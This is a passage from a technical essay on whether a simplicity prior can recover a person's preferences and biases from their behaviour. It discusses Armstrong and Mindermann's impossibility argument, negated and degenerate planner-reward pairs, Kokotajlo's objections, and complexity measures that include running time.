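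A discussion of coffee and heroin below Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* has the same structure. A man drinks coffee every morning, and one could say that he would rather not but can't wake up without it. He has never tried heroin, and one could equally say that this is a mistake, because after trying it he would behave like someone who wants it. Both explanations can fit everything he does. Most people accept the first and are horrified by the second, but their different reactions don't come from his behaviour or from the length of the explanations.

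### Why no observation moves the odds

Compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, so watching the agent never changes the odds between them. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong calls such explanations *prediction-identical*. The prior odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the walker's intended pair stay the same however long anyone watches the walker.

Experiments in unfamiliar cells don't distinguish the two pairs either, because both reproduce the walker's action there. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule out some rewards by placing an agent in a series of environments, but only because they assume the agent is optimal. If the planner is also unknown, a reward that recommends a different action can still be paired with a different planner that produces the action observed.

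One might require the planner to stay the same across similar environments, as Shah and colleagues do. This rules out an agent whose way of planning changes arbitrarily between environments. But it does not rule out the negated pair, because a planner that minimises −R behaves exactly like one that maximises R in every environment.

So far the observer has known the whole policy. With partial data she is also uncertain about which policy the agent follows, and the data can make some rewards much less probable. Even so, the data can never separate a reward from its opposite by more than c bits. Under the simplicity prior, the weight of R after seeing data D is proportional to

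Σ over p of 2^−K(p, R) · P(D | p(R))

The weight of −R is a similar sum, and its terms match these one for one, since each planner p has a partner −p. The partners predict the same behaviour, so P(D | ·) is the same in both terms, and by Proposition 8 the factors 2^−K differ by at most 2^c. Hence

P(−R | D) ≥ 2^−c · P(R | D)

for any data whatever. If c is 10, no reward other than zero can ever have a probability above 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, and if c is 2, none can rise above 80%.

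Shah and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much success at predicting behaviour can differ from success at inferring the reward. They simulated demonstrators walking on 14 × 14 grids in which seven cells carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators were optimal and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, with or without random noise. They used a neural network as the planner and fitted both the network and the rewards to 8,000 of the demonstrators' policies. They then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

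When the researchers began by training the network to imitate optimal agents, the inferred rewards earned about 85% of the maximum on average. Without this step, the rewards earned 2.6% when the researchers fitted the planner and rewards together and −3.9% when they fitted them in turns. On new grids with the walls moved, the versions without the step predicted an optimal demonstrator's next action 72% and 63% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for the versions with it. Predictive accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer the rewards that earned 85%.

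The scores near zero suggest that the inferred rewards were mostly uninformative rather than reversed, since consistently reversed rewards would presumably have scored far below zero. The researchers also penalised large weights in the network instead of using Kolmogorov complexity. This is a rough practical counterpart of a preference for simple planners, but they didn't penalise complicated rewards. Still, they describe the negated pair as one reason some pressure towards a rational planner is needed, and their results indicate that this pressure matters a great deal.

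The assumption that people are nearly rational comes from outside the demonstrations, but ruling out a particular wrong reward need not take much information. Armstrong notes, in the discussion of his earlier post, that rejecting any specific reward takes at most one bit. One bit is enough to choose R over −R once those are the only candidates left. He adds that many other wrong rewards would remain, and that excluding them all would mean specifying the right one in full.

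### Acting on the average reward

A helper who is unsure of the sign may not have to choose between R and −R. She can give each its posterior probability and maximise the average. Let w be the weight of R and w′ the weight of −R. Values are sums of rewards, so the expected value of her policy σ is

w · V(σ, R) + w′ · V(σ, −R) = (w − w′) · V(σ, R)

She therefore acts as if the reward were (w − w′)R, so whenever w is larger than w′, she does exactly what someone certain of R would do.

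With a gap of 10 bits in favour of R, the weights on R and −R are 1,024/1,025 and 1/1,025, and she pursues 0.998R. With a gap of one bit, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and she pursues R/3, which leads to the same policy. A tie gives a reward of zero, so she has no reason to prefer any policy. If the gap is 10 bits in the other direction, she pursues −0.998R and does the greatest possible harm as measured by R. Her policy depends only on which program is shorter, not on how much shorter it is.

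The size of the gap matters when her actions carry a loss that doesn't depend on the sign. Suppose that taking over the walk would gain 0.6 by R but lose her 0.3 of something she values whichever sign is correct. With a gap of 10 bits, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.998, or about 0.599, so she takes over. With a gap of one bit, the expected gain is only 0.2, which is less than the loss, so she stays out.

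The walker's other two rewards hardly affect the calculation. The zero reward adds nothing to the average, and R_π, with a weight of about one in a billion, can do little more than break ties between equally short routes.

The average over all possible rewards is a sum over such opposing pairs, each contributing in proportion to the weight of R minus the weight of −R. If a language treated the two signs evenly, so that K(p, R) = K(−p, −R) for every pair, the average would be zero whatever the data. The helper would then have no reason to prefer one action over another, even if it knew the agent's entire policy. In any actual language, the average comes entirely from small differences in description length within the pairs.

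Averaging is also not a cautious rule. At 1,024 to 1, the helper accepts a chance of about one in a thousand that she is doing the worst possible thing, because the possible gain is as large as the possible loss and far more probable. A helper who wanted to minimize her worst-case regret would ignore the weights, so a gap of a few bits would make no difference to her. She would split her efforts between R and −R, as in the case of the ten shopping days.

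### Whether every theory has such a double

One might object that this argument would undermine simplicity in every subject. Any theory can be given one change and a second change that cancels it, so if simplicity can't distinguish R from −R, it can't distinguish any theory from the version with both changes. On this objection, something must be wrong with the argument, because scientists successfully use a preference for simple theories.

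Armstrong accepts that other theories have such doubles. His example is a theory on which invisible angels push every particle in the universe exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish it from Einstein's theory. The angel theory has a longer description, because it refers to general relativity and then adds the angels, so a simplicity prior gives it less weight. As with the walker's negated pair, the ratio between the two weights never changes.

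He replies that the double makes no practical difference in physics, because either theory works equally well for calculating an orbit. With preferences it makes an enormous difference, because a helper doesn't use the pair (−p, −R) only to predict what the agent will do. She takes −R on its own and maximises it, without the planner's sign change that cancelled the reward's and made the pair harmless.

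Even in physics, the choice between theories that make the same predictions can matter. A reader of the post pointed out that someone who cares about angels might act differently if he believed in them, although his predictions would stay the same. This rather supports Armstrong's point, because the double still matters only when somebody wants to act on a part of the theory that observation cannot reach. The reply also holds if simplicity works as well for preferences as for physics. A ratio of 1,024 to 1 is the same in both, but in physics nobody loses anything if the less probable theory is true, whereas here the helper may.

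Another objection is that the two explanations may not really differ. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, quotes a commenter called Veedrac, who argued that simplicity may fail to separate (p, R) from (−p, −R) yet still separate a physical person who competently seeks good outcomes from one who incompetently seeks bad ones. Veedrac gave the example of a chess program that looks for the move with the highest score. A second program negates the scores and looks for the lowest, but runs on a computer that swaps how positive and negative numbers are stored. The same wires carry the same signals in both cases, so it is hard to say what fact about the machine makes one program rational and the other anti-rational.

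Armstrong replied that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation people choose to adopt towards A, not a fact about the world. On this view, the chess example is expected, because two interpretations can describe the same wires. The view also implies that there may be no hidden sign that a better prior could reveal.

Veedrac thought that, in creatures that feel, a brain that sought misery by mistake might be physically more complicated than one that sought pleasure, because misery and pleasure seem to differ in themselves and not only in the sign a theorist gives them. If so, a short description of the brain could favour one sign even though a short description of the policy does not. But the evidence would be about how the brain works or what its states are like, and neither the policy nor its length in bits contains that information.

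## Whether the intended explanation is longer than the policy

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are within a few bits of the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour, but it doesn't establish how long the intended pair is. If the intended pair is the shortest, a simplicity prior favours it, at least slightly. If it is a thousand bits longer than the shortest, the prior gives it almost no weight. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much longer. They conjecture informally (Conjecture 9) that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair for a human policy is not close to the minimum length among compatible pairs.

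They have no proof of the conjecture because they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they note that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, since it would yield an algorithm for finding the pair. They therefore support the conjecture with three arguments, which they describe as mostly qualitative.

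### The bits that the policy does not supply

A planner and a reward together determine the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a constant number of extra bits to output the policy as well. The chain rule then splits the length of the pair in two:

K(p, R) = K(π) + K((p, R) | π\*) + O(1)

Here π\* is the shortest program for the policy. The second-to-last term is the *excess*, d, which is the number of bits needed to specify the pair given π\*. For a degenerate pair, d is about the length of the wrapper. Nobody knows d for the intended pair, and Conjecture 9 amounts to the claim that d is large in that case.

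The excess also determines how probable the intended pair is once the observer knows the whole policy. The pair's prior weight is about 2^−(K(π)+d), and the weights of all the compatible pairs add up to about 2^−K(π), within a constant factor. The degenerate pairs alone contribute nearly that much, and Leonid Levin's coding theorem limits the total, because it shows that all the programs that output π together weigh at most a constant times as much as the shortest one. Dividing the intended pair's weight by the total gives it a probability of roughly 2^−d. If the excess is 100 bits, the probability is about 1 in 10^30, within the same constant factor.

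K(π) cancels out of the odds. A human policy might take billions of bits to describe, but every compatible pair has to include them. Supporting Conjecture 9 therefore requires showing that human aims and mistakes are complicated in ways that π\* doesn't already cover, not just that they are complicated.

The grid walker's 40 mistakes took 303 bits to describe but added nothing to the excess, because the shortest program for the policy listed them too. Suppose instead that people who know the walker regard some of the 40 turns as mistakes and the rest as detours it enjoys, and that no rule predicts which are which. The labels can then add as many as 40 bits that the policy doesn't contain. If they add all 40 bits, (p_π, 0) becomes about 34 million times as probable as the intended pair.

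### Numerical detail about biases

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that having an intuition for bias is different from being able to write down a planner and a reward, so judging whether a decision is irrational may not be as simple as many people expect. Their example is a study of anchoring by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A description of someone's planner has to include the exact size of this effect, explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and account for how susceptible this particular person is.

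A pair also determines the person's regret in every state, so a reasonable pair contains a lot of numerical information about bias. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities that feel effortless to people, such as social skills, can be very hard to specify as algorithms.

All of this makes K(p, R) large, but much of the detail is already in the policy. π gives the price a person would offer for the chocolate or the wine after thinking of any two digits. A short program can get the size of the effect for that person and product by subtracting the price offered after one pair of digits from the price offered after another.

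The policy doesn't contain the judgement that the digits should make no difference. People also pay more for better-tasting chocolate, as Armstrong remarked in a later discussion of the paper, and nobody calls that a bias. So the extra length comes mainly from labelling which influences people count as mistakes and which they count as reasons, and from specifying the price the person would have offered without the mistake.

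There could be hundreds of labels, since the paper refers to hundreds of known biases. If 300 influences each needed a one-bit label, and nothing predicted the labels, d would be 300 bits. That is negligible next to the billions of bits in the policy, but it would still reduce the probability of the intended pair to around 2^−300. But a single principle might generate most of the labels. For example, the principle might be that an influence is a mistake if it has no bearing on how the goods will be used. The excess would then be the length of that principle, including whatever it takes to define "bearing".

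Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wrote a reply to the paper, made the same objection in general terms. An enormous, messy neural network produces human behaviour in a very varied environment, so one should expect the policy to be complicated too. Showing that the intended pair is complicated is at best half of the argument, which must also show that something else generates the policy in fewer bits.

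### Disagreement about what is rational

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that anyone who divides a policy into a planner and a reward has to make many choices that the policy doesn't settle. This bears directly on d. Their evidence is that people make the choices differently:

- Between cultures: Miller, in 1984, compared American and Indian explanations of the same behaviours and found systematic differences. Nisbett and colleagues, and Brück, found that basic intuitions about rationality vary as well.
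- Within a culture: Slovic and Tversky, in 1974, asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people choose in a way that no assignment of utilities to the prizes can explain. Their participants disagreed about which choices were rational.
- Within one person: when Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds and contradicted what they had said before. Schuman and Ludwig, in 1983, found that people's reports of their own values depend on the order of the questions.

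Scopelliti and colleagues also found that people are partly blind to their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an account of the smoker's aims and mistakes also carries information about the culture, personality and history of whoever gave it, and about how they were asked. The smoker's policy doesn't need to contain most of this information.

The coding theorem gives a rough lower limit on how many bits the disagreement implies. At most about 2^k compatible pairs can have an excess of k bits or less, so if people's judgements lead to M different pairs, most of those pairs must have an excess of at least about log₂ M bits. If all eight billion people judged the smoker a thousand times each, and no two accounts were the same, M would be eight trillion and log₂ M about 43. The excess of a typical account could be far higher than this.

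However, Conjecture 9 is about any reasonable pair, and the count allows a few of them to have almost no excess. A helper who would accept any reasonable account of the smoker needs only one of them to be short. Disagreement gives her more accounts to choose from, so the variety that makes a typical account long may also make a short one more likely to exist.

Kokotajlo objected to a different part of the argument. He called it a fallacy to infer that the pair is more complex than the policy because it contains more information, since every way of generating a policy contains information that the policy leaves open. A pair can contain much that the policy doesn't imply and still take very few extra bits to describe. For example, the smoker's behaviour doesn't imply that he wants nothing, but given π\*, a wrapper of perhaps 15 bits is enough to specify (p_π, 0), the pair in which he wants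 nothing.

The inference is valid if "more information" means more bits given π\*, since the chain rule then adds those bits to the length of the pair. But studies of disagreement show only that people can judge the same policy differently, and don't measure how long a program would have to be to reproduce any one of those judgements from π\*.

### The failure to find a procedure

If a short program could turn a human policy into the intended pair, somebody might have found it by now. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure, and they take this as an indication, though not a proof, that none exists. They give several examples. Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together, is underdefined and disputed. Samuelson's theory of revealed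 preference is explicit, but it infers preferences from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is rational. Taken too far, it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail. Behavioural economists have criticised the theory and offered alternatives such as prospect theory, and others have criticised those economists in turn. Machine learning researchers had only begun to work on the problem when the paper appeared.

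How strongly this failure suggests that no short procedure exists depends on how easily people would have found one. Short programs can be extremely hard to find. For example, the output of a good pseudo-random number generator looks patternless to anyone without the seed, although the generator and the seed together might take only a few hundred bits. The excess is also the length of a program that takes π\* as its input, but philosophers and economists have worked from small samples of behaviour. They have never had the complete policy of even one person, let alone the shortest program for it.

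The failure is better evidence that no procedure is both short and easy to state in everyday terms. If one existed, such as "people want whatever they choose when they are not in a hurry", someone would probably have proposed it and others would have agreed.

One of three reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, complained that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper had no experimental support for its claims about human behaviour, and that no human performed a task in it. This is a little harsh, since the paper cites many experiments on people. But those experiments were not designed to estimate a description length, and a finding such as "people disagree about the Allais paradox" is hard to convert into a number of bits.

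### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

The three arguments do not rule out the possibility that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy, which Kokotajlo called the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the smoker's behaviour contains a planner with his actual weaknesses and a reward with his actual aims, and applies the planner to the reward.

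Proposition 7 is compatible with this. As with the walker, each degenerate pair would be the intended pair with something added, so someone who tried planner-reward pairs from shortest to longest would reach the intended one first, though only by a small margin.

Kokotajlo doesn't believe the hypothesis. He put it forward to show what the paper would have to refute, and he suspects for other reasons that a simplicity prior won't find people's preferences. But he offers one case in which people seem to reason as if the hypothesis were true. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives where others can see, and gives to charities that achieve nothing. One explanation is that he does care, with a separate excuse for each of these facts. Another is that he wants other people, and himself, to believe he cares. The second explanation is much shorter, and many people would accept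 it for that reason.

This is good evidence that people use simplicity when they judge motives. It is weaker evidence that simplicity would be enough by itself, because anyone who compares these two explanations has already set aside the ones in which the man wants nothing or wants to do exactly what he does. Kokotajlo says that a single case could refute the hypothesis but not establish it.

### Laws and initial conditions

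Kokotajlo also argued that the paper proves too much. Suppose a physicist wants to divide the entire history of the universe, E, into initial conditions C and laws L, so that L(C) = E. In one degenerate division, the initial conditions are an empty void and the law is that E then happens. In another, the initial conditions are E itself and the law does nothing. Both divisions take only a few more bits to describe than the shortest program for E.

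The paper's three arguments also apply to physics. The true laws and conditions are complicated, they include facts that E leaves open, and physicists have long searched for them without complete success. If these arguments showed that simplicity can't identify a person's aims, they would also show that it can't identify the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

How one divides E matters for questions about what would have happened under other conditions. Kokotajlo asks, for example, whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the law is that E happens whatever the conditions, changing the conditions makes no difference, which implies that publishing the codes would have been safe.

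Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, including in situations that never arise. This corresponds to finding the policy, which also covers unobserved situations, and physicists would succeed given unlimited data and computing power. An observer who knows the whole policy can already make such predictions but still has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward. Kokotajlo answered that someone who knew every event in history would likewise still need to separate laws from conditions to answer questions about what might have been. Armstrong thought that physics has a natural way of making the division and that preferences have none, and he suggested that the analogy would not bring them closer to agreement.

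Another reader pointed out a more specific difference. The same laws act on one state of the universe after another, so E contains a vast number of examples of what they do with different inputs. But a planner's input is an entire reward function, and the observer sees the planner act on only one. To learn how the smoker's planner would handle other rewards, she would have to watch it pursue other aims.

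This difference could add to the excess. By definition, the intended planner gives a policy for every reward function, so it has to specify what the smoker would do if he cared only about money, or only about stamps. His actual policy, π\*, need not specify this. If π\* has no separate, replaceable component for his aims, whoever writes down the planner has to supply a rule for these cases.

The analogy with physics succeeds against the three arguments in their general form, because premises that also hold in physics can't be enough to show that simplicity fails. But it doesn't support the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The corresponding claim in physics has separate evidence, since short equations reproduce a very wide range of measurements. Nobody has a short planner and reward that reproduce a person's behaviour with similar accuracy.

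### The bias function and the zipped files

An earlier version of the paper contained a more formal argument. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, defined a function B that measures how far each action falls short of the best immediate reward:

B(p, R)(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max over a of R(s, a)

For (p_π, 0) and (p_g, R_π), B is 0 in every state, and for (−p_g, −R_π) it is −1 in every state. For the intended pair it should vary in a complicated way, partly because people make mistakes and partly because sensible planning often means giving up an immediate reward. (B therefore counts walking past a donut for the sake of one's health as irrational. This does no harm here, since B only has to be something that one can compute from the pair.)

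Their theorem uses a constant C, large enough to cover the length of each of the basic operations. The degenerate pairs then take at most K(π) + 4C bits. Anyone who has the intended pair can compute both π and B from it, so

K(p, R) ≥ K(π, B) − C

They then assume that describing the policy and the bias function together takes more than K(π) + 5C bits. The intended pair therefore takes more than K(π) + 4C bits, so it is longer than all three degenerate pairs.

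The proof is correct, but by the chain rule the assumption means that B contains more than about 5C bits of information that π\* doesn't, which is very nearly the conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a simple way of getting from the policy to B would undermine the theorem.

Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann also saw this. The reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the authors had picked the number 5 to make the proof work. C has to satisfy several inequalities and might be large, which would make the assumption even stronger. If C were 50 bits, for example, B would have to add more than 250 bits to the policy. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the score. The published paper replaces the theorem with Conjecture 9, a more accurate label for what the argument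 supports.

Armstrong returned to the bias function in his exchange with Kokotajlo and explained it with compressed files. Suppose two files are each compressed as far as possible. One unzips to a picture and a small blank image, and the other unzips to the same picture and a large, detailed image. If the detailed image is even slightly independent of the picture, the file that contains it must be larger. The picture stands for the policy, the blank image for the trivial biases of a degenerate pair, and the detailed image for the biases in the intended pair.

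The important words are "slightly independent", because how much the detailed image adds depends on how much of it one can reconstruct from the picture, not just on how detailed it is. A photographic negative of the picture would be as detailed as the picture, but would add only the few bits needed to specify the inversion. A photograph of a different place would add nearly its full size.

Armstrong claims that the intended pair takes more bits than the policy and the biases together, which in turn take more bits than the policy alone. Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question, because under his hypothesis the intended pair is about as long as the policy. He aimed the objection at the first comparison, which is sound, up to a constant, for any function that one can compute from the pair. The second comparison is the one that begs the question, because nobody has shown that the policy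 and the biases together take many more bits than the policy alone.

Armstrong largely conceded this. He agreed that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but said that this claim needs support and that the fact that nobody has found such a construction counts against it. The formal argument therefore rests on the failure to find one.

Kokotajlo also argued that the reasoning about extra information leads to an impossible conclusion. Every program for a policy contains information that the policy doesn't, he said, so by Armstrong's reasoning even the shortest program would be more complex than the policy. He gave the example of the phrase "20 digits of 9's", which is shorter than the number it describes even though it also contains the spelling of "digits". Armstrong replied that he was considering only the planner and the reward as functions, not the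 text of any program.

Armstrong is right that B doesn't depend on how anyone writes the program, but this doesn't fully answer Kokotajlo's example. Describing the text of π\* takes only a constant number of bits more than describing π, because a program can print its own text as well as its output. Anything a short procedure can extract from that text therefore takes almost no extra bits to describe. If the text contains the intended planner and reward as recognisable parts, then B also takes almost no extra bits, however complicated it is.

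In a footnote to one of his comments, Armstrong gave a way to measure the missing information. The method is to count the programs that generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that outputs both the policy and the bias function. If there are n of them, picking out the one that also outputs the bias function takes log₂(n) bits. If that program is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, n is small, and the biases add little information.

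This agrees with the coding theorem, which limits n to about 2 to the power of the difference in length. A difference of 10 bits allows about 1,024 programs, up to a constant factor, so choosing one takes about 10 bits. The footnote correctly links the extra length to the missing information, but it doesn't determine either.

### The chance of being the shortest

Another commenter gave a reason to doubt the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis without estimating d. The commenter argued that there must be a large number N of pairs about as complex as the intended one. If each were equally likely to be the shortest, the intended pair would have a 1/N chance, which is close to zero. The commenter expected the reply that simplicity and correctness go together, and found it somewhat appealing for the laws of physics in the limit of infinite data, but plainly false for planners and rewards.

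Kokotajlo replied that theories of similar complexity need not be equally complex. Adding a small twist to a theory T makes a theory T\* that is slightly longer, so a search for the simplest theory will never select T\* over T. The walker's rivals were of this kind, so thousands more like them wouldn't have reduced the intended pair's chance of being the shortest.

The figure of 1/N is more reasonable for rivals unrelated to the intended pair. Suppose that neuroscientists could describe a person's behaviour in a thousand unrelated ways, all about equally long, and that only one description divided the behaviour into the aims and mistakes that people recognise. Without further information, they would have little reason to expect that description to be the shortest. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the number of independent rivals, which nobody has counted.

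Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't establish Conjecture 9. The intended pair could miss being the shortest by only a few bits, whereas the conjecture says that it isn't close to the minimum. If a thousand pairs lie within 10 bits of the shortest and the intended pair is one of them, both the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis and Conjecture 9 are false. An observer who always picks the shortest pair would then almost certainly pick a wrong one, while an observer who weights all the pairs by the prior would give the intended one a small but not negligible probability.

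### What would have to be true of the brain

The remaining disagreement is about the shortest program for a human policy, which may be something like a compressed simulation of the person's brain or something no one has thought of. Either way, how much longer the intended explanation is than the policy, if at all, depends on how the parts of that program correspond to what people call aims and mistakes.

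The program may keep the smoker's aims separate from everything else. If one could replace the part that represents his aims without changing his foresight, habits or weakness of will, then the intended planner would be the program with that part removed. It would automatically give a policy for other rewards, and the intended explanation would be only slightly longer than the policy.

But even a small excess may make the intended pair longer than the degenerate pairs. Suppose that π\* is a billion bits long and that the aims start at some particular point in it. Specifying one point among a billion takes about 30 bits. If the intended pair needed no other extra bits and the wrapper for (p_π, 0) took 15, as it did for the walker, the pair in which the smoker wants nothing would still be 32,768 times as probable as the intended one. Even if the brain has a separate place for its aims, the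 Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis therefore also needs the shortest program to be organised so that extracting the planner and the reward from it takes fewer bits than telling it to ignore its input.

People's aims may also have no separate place in the mind. The commenter who proposed the 1/N argument would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they try to maximise and that drives their behaviour. Kokotajlo similarly expects better theories of the mind to explain behaviour by many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People will then have to debate which components a helper should serve and which she should improve on, and the debate may be partly philosophical. Whatever they decide, specifying the decision would take bits that π\* doesn't contain.

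Those extra bits probably have an upper limit, because the smoker can judge other people. Armstrong says that dividing behaviour into aims and mistakes is simple given the human theory of mind (the ability to work out what others want and believe) and complicated without it. The smoker has a theory of mind too, and his policy includes what he would say if someone described a man like himself and asked what that man really wants. A program could put that question to π\* and turn the answers into a reward. A question of fifty words takes a few hundred bits, and the rule for interpreting the answers takes more. That might put the excess in the hundreds or thousands of bits, far less than the billions in the policy, but enough for the prior to give the pair almost no probability. The answers would also depend on the wording, as Schuman and Ludwig's result about the order of questions suggests,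 and nothing in the policy guarantees that they are true.

Even if the shortest program contains a planner and a reward, the reward might not be the intended one. Suppose the part of a smoker's brain that drives his choices represents his craving for cigarettes, and his wish to quit affects little except what he says. The shortest program might then consist of a fairly competent planner and a reward for smoking. The prior would favor an explanation that matches a real division in his brain, but a helper who relied on it would buy him cigarettes rather than help him quit.

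## Whether another measure of complexity changes the result

In Propositions 7 and 8, the complexity of an explanation is its Kolmogorov complexity in one fixed language. Someone who wants to find the intended pair with a simplicity prior could change the language, count running time as well as length, or limit the planner and the reward separately. Armstrong and Mindermann consider all three changes, mostly in an appendix, and conclude that none solves the problem. Their arguments are brief, and each change fails for a different reason.

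### Changing the language

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how easy it is to rig a language, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's example where "0" stands for the intended pair. The construction starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin tosses. A second machine prints this string when its program is "0". When its program starts with "1", it runs the rest as a program for the ordinary machine. The string now has a one-bit program, and everything else needs a program one bit longer than before. The second machine can compute whatever the first can, and the theory provides no obvious reason to consider it the worse choice.

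If the shortcut outputs the grid walker's intended pair instead of the coin tosses, the pair shrinks from 513 bits to 1, while (p_π, 0) grows from 528 bits to 529. The gap widens this much only because programs that begin with "1" can't use the shortcut. If they could call it as a subroutine, a program could get the intended pair using about one bit, apply the planner to the reward and wrap the result as (p_π, 0). The intended pair's lead would then return to roughly 15 bits, the length of the wrapper.

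Even languages that nobody has rigged can rank two pairs differently when the gap between them is small. With translators of 5,000 bits each way, the gap can change by up to 10,000 bits, because one pair may get longer while the other gets shorter. The walker's gaps were 10, 15 and 30 bits. Switching between real languages would mostly change both pairs' lengths by similar amounts, but a minor convention can reverse a gap of 15 bits. For instance, a bare policy might stand for the pair (p_π, 0) in a language that requires a 20-bit declaration for a planner that uses its input.

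One explanation is shorter than another in every description language only if the gap between their lengths keeps growing until it exceeds any constant that a change of language can add. The gap between a good explanation of the smoker and a utility function that rewards his recorded history grows this way. If the weather and the queue add five incompressible bits a day, the record grows by 10,000 bits in 2,000 days.

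More data doesn't lengthen any compatible pair, and a more complicated agent doesn't help the intended pair. The intended pair can be shorter than the degenerate pairs by at most the fixed length needed to apply a planner and add a wrapper, and shorter than the negated pair by at most c. No such limit is known for how much longer it can be than the degenerate pairs, since nobody has shown a limit on the extra information it contains. So the only result that could hold in every language is one against the intended pair.

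Müller tried to remove the dependence on language altogether. An ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to emulate the rigged machine, but the rigged machine needs only one bit to emulate the ordinary one, so perhaps unnatural machines are those that are hard to emulate. Müller considered a random walk from each machine to the machines it emulates, and hoped to weight each machine by the long-run share of time the walk spends there. These shares do not exist for the set of all universal machines, because some machines mostly emulate slightly altered copies of themselves, and the walk can follow a chain of these copies and never return.

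The method does work for some smaller sets of machines. But relabelling the outputs of every machine in such a set by a computable rule gives another set that works equally well, and Müller argues that any other method would have the same ambiguity. Exchanging every pair (p, R) for (−p, −R) is one such relabelling. For each language in which R has a shorter description than −R, it gives a language in which −R has the shorter one, and Müller's argument suggests that there is no general principle for choosing between them.

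### Charging for running time

The greedy pair (p_g, R_π) looks slow to run, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores but a measure that includes running time might penalise. Armstrong and Mindermann define two such measures:

Kt(p, R) = min [ l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log₂ t ]

KT(p, R) = min [ l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t ]

Here α_p and α_R are programs for the planner and the reward, l is the length of a program, and t is the time needed to generate the policy by running α_p on α_R. The minimum is over all programs for the two functions. Doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt, which derives from the work of Leonid Levin, while each step adds one bit to KT.

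Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a prior that matches Kt, giving a program of length l and running time t the weight 2^(−l)/t. Such priors, called speed priors, have one clear advantage over the simplicity prior, because a finite search can find the program that attains an object's Kt. Phase i of the search runs every program of length l up to i for 2^(i−l) steps. A program finishes in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i, so the first phase that produces the object gives its Kt, rounded up.

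Under either measure, (p_π, 0) is about as complex as π, because its planner ignores the reward and runs the program for π once, which takes about as long as running π itself. No compatible pair can be much less complex than π, because running the pair generates π. The proof of Proposition 7 therefore still works for this pair when running time is included.

The greedy pair does become more complex under Kt. The planner p_g checks the reward of every action, and each check runs π once to see whether π chooses that action. If A is the set of actions, π runs |A| times per decision, which adds log₂|A| bits. The walker has four moves, so this adds 2 bits. A larger set of actions can add many more. For example, a person who replies with a 100-character message in a 32-character alphabet chooses among 2^500 actions, so trying each one would add 500 bits.

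Suppose that generating the walker's whole policy takes 2^20 steps, or about a million. The programs from the earlier example then cost:

| Pair | Length | Length + log₂ time | Length + time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R), intended | 513 | 533 | 1,049,089 |
| (−p, −R) | 523 | 543 | 1,049,099 |
| (p_π, 0) | 528 | 548 | 1,049,104 |
| (p_g, R_π) | 543 | 565 | 4,194,847 |

(The table assumes that the sign changes take no time. A programmer can arrange this by giving the goal a value of −1 and having the planner look for the lowest total instead of the highest.)

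In the last column, the greedy pair is now more than three million bits behind. That gap doesn't rule it out, because KT is a minimum over all programs, and the programs in the column no longer give that minimum when every step adds a bit. A lookup table for the policy takes 2,048 bits. If reading it takes ten steps per cell, (p_π, 0) with the table inside totals about 12,300 bits, far less than anything in the column.

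The intended pair could use the same table whenever the reward is the usual one. It would still have to contain the 10 bits that specify the goal and the 200-bit path planner, because a planner must return a policy for every reward. It would also need time to check which reward it had been given. It is therefore at least 210 bits more complex than (p_π, 0) under this measure, whereas under plain Kolmogorov complexity it was 15 bits simpler. The result changes because a heavy penalty on running time favours a table of memorised moves, which doesn't need a goal.

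### Planners that read the reward's program

Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 10 removes even the small amount of complexity that Kt adds to the greedy pair. They sketch the proof using two wrappers. The first, W, turns a program for π into a program for R_π. The second, W′, wraps the greedy planner and checks whether the reward program has the form W(α) for some program α. If it does, W′ extracts α, runs it once and returns the result. Otherwise, W′ runs the ordinary greedy planner.

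W′ computes the same function as the greedy planner p_g, but faster. Their outputs match for every reward because the greedy choice under R_π is π's own action. The pair is now only slightly longer than π and takes only slightly more time to run, and the same trick works for (−p_g, −R_π).

The proof needs the extra assumption that a planner receives the source code of a program that computes the reward. In the original setup, a planner receives only the reward function. It can evaluate the reward for an action in a state, but without access to the calculation it can't distinguish two programs that compute the same reward.

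One can avoid this assumption with a slightly different reward. Number the actions from 1 to N and let

R(s, a) = 1 − |a − π(s)| / N

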